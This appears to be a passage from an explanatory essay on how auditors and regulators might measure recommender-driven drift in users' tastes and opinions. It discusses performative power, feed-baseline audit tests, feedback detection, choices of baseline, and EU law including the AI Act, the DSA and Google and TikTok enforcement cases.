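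The average also can't show that a service keeps to the cap for each person, since a few people can change a lot while the average stays small. Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the recommendation.

Longer trials need far fewer people, because the required number falls with the square of the shift.

| Recommendations, all in one direction | Total shift if nothing fades | People needed per group |
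|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 640,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 64 |

But a longer trial reveals less about each step. A shift of 0.1 after 100 recommendations could come from 100 steps of 0.001, which are within the cap, or from 20 steps of 0.005, which exceed it. The two groups' experiences also diverge as people click on different things and follow different accounts. Random assignment still shows that the service caused the difference, but not which recommendations did.

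This is a reason for anyone worried about cumulative drift to limit the total shift instead of each step. An auditor needs only about 256 people per group to detect a total shift of 0.05, but she has to wait until the drift has happened and find a control group that the service hasn't influenced.

### Measuring a platform's power

Performative power, which measures how much a firm could change people's data, does not require a model of the users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

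P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where z(u) is a person's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The choice of data and distance determines which kind of influence P measures. For a video service, z(u) might be the time a viewer spends on radical content, or the features of the videos that a creator uploads.

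Hardt and colleagues prove that the populations under any two permitted models are at most 2P apart, since each is at most P from the current population. In a stateless population, total drift is therefore at most 2P.

But the definition considers actions at only one point in time. If people remember earlier actions, each new action starts from where the last one left them. An auditor could measure a service's power afresh each morning and find 0.001 every time, while the service moved people by 0.3 over 300 days.

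Hardt and colleagues obtain lower bounds on P from existing studies of how an item's position affects what people choose. In one study of search advertising, moving an advertisement from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. A firm that can swap the two places for everyone therefore has a power of at least 0.0048, provided what one person sees doesn't affect what others click.

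In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such effects without the platform's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds while it randomly chose whether and how to rearrange the page. It recorded the position of each click but not what people searched for. In five months, 85 participants supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

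Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. For searches where Google displayed a shopping box, a one-place demotion combined with the advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, at least compared with other rankings that treat everyone alike. There were still signs that Google's order reflected relevance better than the others. For example, Google's first result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

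The experiment could not have detected drift, because it assigned a new arrangement to each search, so the same person saw many of them. This design assumes that an arrangement does not affect what the person does in later searches, but drift consists of such lasting effects. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly to make the assumption plausible. To measure drift, they would have had to keep each participant on one arrangement and compare people instead of clicks. With 85 people and a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest shift they could reliably detect would be about 0.12.

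### Comparing a feed with a baseline feed

An auditor can check what the platform shows people, without measuring the people themselves. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposed a test of whether a platform treats two users alike, for example two who differ only in sexual orientation. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapted the test to compare a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed, such as chronological posts from the accounts she follows.

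The auditor chooses some users, who can be invented, and has the platform generate both feeds for each. She fits the same statistical model to the two feeds and compares the estimated parameters. The platform fails if

(θ̂′ − θ̂″)ᵀ I (θ̂′ − θ̂″) > (2/m) χ²(1 − α).

Here θ̂′ and θ̂″ are the two estimates, m is the number of posts in each feed, and α is the permitted rate of false alarms. The Fisher information matrix I measures how precisely one can estimate the parameters from a feed, and χ²(1 − α) is a threshold from a standard statistical table. The test requires no data on real users or knowledge of how the algorithm works.

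The test is meant to ensure that, if the feeds pass, nobody could confidently tell from a person's later decisions which one she had read. Cen and Shah argue that this holds even for a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible. But their guarantee assumes long feeds of independently drawn posts, and it applies to each run of the test separately.

Passing every audit may or may not bound a reader's total drift. Suppose each feed has 100 posts, which the auditor scores from 0 to 1 for political slant, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With α at 5%, the platform fails only if the feed's average differs from the baseline's by more than 0.055. Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run the test itself in advance, so it could keep every feed's average 0.05 above the baseline's. Suppose a reader starts at 0.50 and moves 1% of the way towards the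 average of each feed she reads.

If the baseline feed always averages 0.50, the filtered feed always averages 0.55. Her opinion approaches 0.55 and goes no further, so the audit limits her total drift. But the baseline feed depends on the accounts she follows, and people on X followed more conservative accounts after switching to its algorithm. If her choice of accounts shifts with her opinion, each filtered feed averages 0.05 above her current opinion and moves it by 0.0005. After 600 feeds, each of which passes the audit, her opinion is at 0.80.

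The permitted difference also grows as the posts become more varied. If their standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the platform may lean by 0.11. Cen and Shah welcome this as an incentive to show people more diverse content, but it also gives the platform more room to push in one direction.

Pooling feeds makes the test stricter. With 100 feeds (10,000 posts), the permitted difference in the example falls to 0.0055. Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, designed an audit that covers a period rather than single feeds, partly because a platform could pass a single-feed test by behaving well only during the test. They model each feed as a chain in which the current item determines the probabilities for the next one, then compare these probabilities between the filtered and reference feeds. The period must be long enough for every kind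 of content to appear often.

Their main version averages the differences over users, which leaves people free to change their opinions gradually. It could therefore miss a strong influence on a few people. Pooling also doesn't solve the problem of a moving baseline. A constant lean of 0.005 would pass the stricter test in the example and still move the reader from 0.50 to 0.80 in 6,000 feeds, or 20 months at ten a day.

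An auditor could use the accounts each person followed on a certain date as the baseline. After a few years, though, many of those accounts would be inactive, and the audit would count every account they had since chosen for themselves as a departure from the baseline.

### Is the recommender causing the drift?

Tastes and opinions also change because of news, fashion and friends. Engineers have many ways to detect changes in the data reaching a model, but these don't reveal the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for detecting changes that the model itself causes.

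A lender, for example, could divide applicants into bands by income, then approve one band and reject the next, whatever the applicants' merits. It would swap the decisions each time it had received a fixed number of applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, applicants from each band should become more common while the lender is approving that band. An outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the lender swaps, so a statistical test can separate it from the effect of the approvals.

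In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. It was poor at finding weak feedback. When only one of two classes responded to predictions, it detected the weakest feedback in 10% of runs, the same as its false alarm rate. It detected feedback ten times as strong in 72% of runs and feedback a hundred times as strong in 94%.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that the method has to detect the feedback before the ordinary model brings the population to a stable state, because the data stop changing after that. A population that had drifted far and then settled would therefore look undisturbed. A standard detector that relies on rising prediction errors failed in every test, since feedback can make predictions more accurate.

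The researchers know of no real dataset in which anyone has identified such drift, so they added artificial feedback to three existing ones. The method worked almost perfectly on two but failed on the third, a credit-card fraud dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. It also requires making some wrong decisions deliberately. A music service could recommend the wrong songs for a while without doing much harm, but wrong decisions by a lender or a hospital could do serious harm.

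Auditors can sometimes learn the same thing from existing records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the operator must have recorded its predictions as well as the outcomes. They add that making the predictions partly at random is one way to separate the effects of the predictions from those of people's characteristics. If a service always gives listeners with the same history the same score, and the score varies smoothly with the history, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the history or the score led a listener to play a song.

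### Which baseline, and when is a change a harm?

Suppose Ana's taste was at 0.50 when she joined a music service and is now at 0.65. Without the service, her friends would have moved it to 0.60. Her baseline feed, made up of songs by the artists she now follows, averages 0.66. Her taste is then 0.15 from where it started, 0.05 from where it would have been without the service, and 0.01 from her baseline feed. Only the first distance exceeds a limit of 0.10.

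The course the user would have taken without the recommender is the best baseline for judging what the service did, but it is the hardest to observe. Her starting point requires only an old survey, although we would then attribute her friends' influence to the service. The baseline feed is available at any time, but it may already reflect years of recommendations.

None of these distances shows whether Ana is worse off. People usually defend recommenders by saying that they benefit people by learning what they prefer and supplying it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this defence lacks a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories. Changing preferences make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues found weaknesses in judging a system by either the old preferences or the new ones.

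Cen and colleagues are more permissive. Their audit allows a platform to show more conspiracy theories to a user who follows accounts that spread them. They quote the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who asks whether the law should stop platforms from giving people trashy but legal content that their behaviour suggests they want. This view respects people's choices and keeps governments from deciding what people should like, but it is less convincing when the platform has shaped those choices.

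Researchers also disagree about whether operators should try to prevent such influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two positions that Khosrowi distinguished in earlier work. The appraisal view holds that a prediction's influence can be good and that operators may make use of it, while the mitigation view holds that they should counteract it. Khosrowi rejects both, because the first may let values shape models in ways that make the models less credible, and the second may give up benefits.

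A third possibility is to judge how the change came about. A shift of 0.15 seems harmless if Ana knew that the service was introducing her to electronic music, could easily have refused, and is glad of the result, whereas a shift of 0.02 could be a serious wrong if a service exploited her loneliness to make her more hostile to her neighbours. A limit on distance cannot distinguish these cases, and is easier to defend as a restriction on how much power one company should have over many people. Hardt and colleagues treat performative power as a sign of potential harm that merits investigation, and say that showing actual harm requires further argument.

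### What the law measures

European law sets no numerical limit on drift, but the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

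The comparison with what people would otherwise have decided resembles a baseline without the recommender. Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time" in a passage about systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Courts can use the recital to interpret the Act, but it creates no separate duty. A recommender that slowly shifted people's tastes without any manipulative technique would probably still fall outside this ban, however large the total shift.

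The Digital Services Act (2022) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they manipulate users. At least once a year, these companies must assess systemic risks from their services, including their recommenders, and take reasonable measures against those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, children and mental health. The companies must also undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

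That last option could serve as a baseline feed, and access to data could allow long studies. But each company assesses its own service, so ten companies could each report a small influence without anyone adding them up. The Act also doesn't specify what to measure, so a company could assess the risk to public debate without estimating how far its users' opinions have moved or how quickly those opinions would return.

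The European Commission has enforced the Act in cases that include some about design and transparency. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the personalised recommender. That case comes closest to drift, but it concerns compulsive use. None of the three cases was based on a measured change in people's tastes or opinions.

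Competition law has come closer to measuring a platform's influence. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission's evidence included estimates of how many clicks a result loses when it moves down the page, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later found an effect of similar size for a move of two places. But the law was protecting rivals from losing traffic, so the Commission did not need to find out whether the rankings had changed what anyone wanted.
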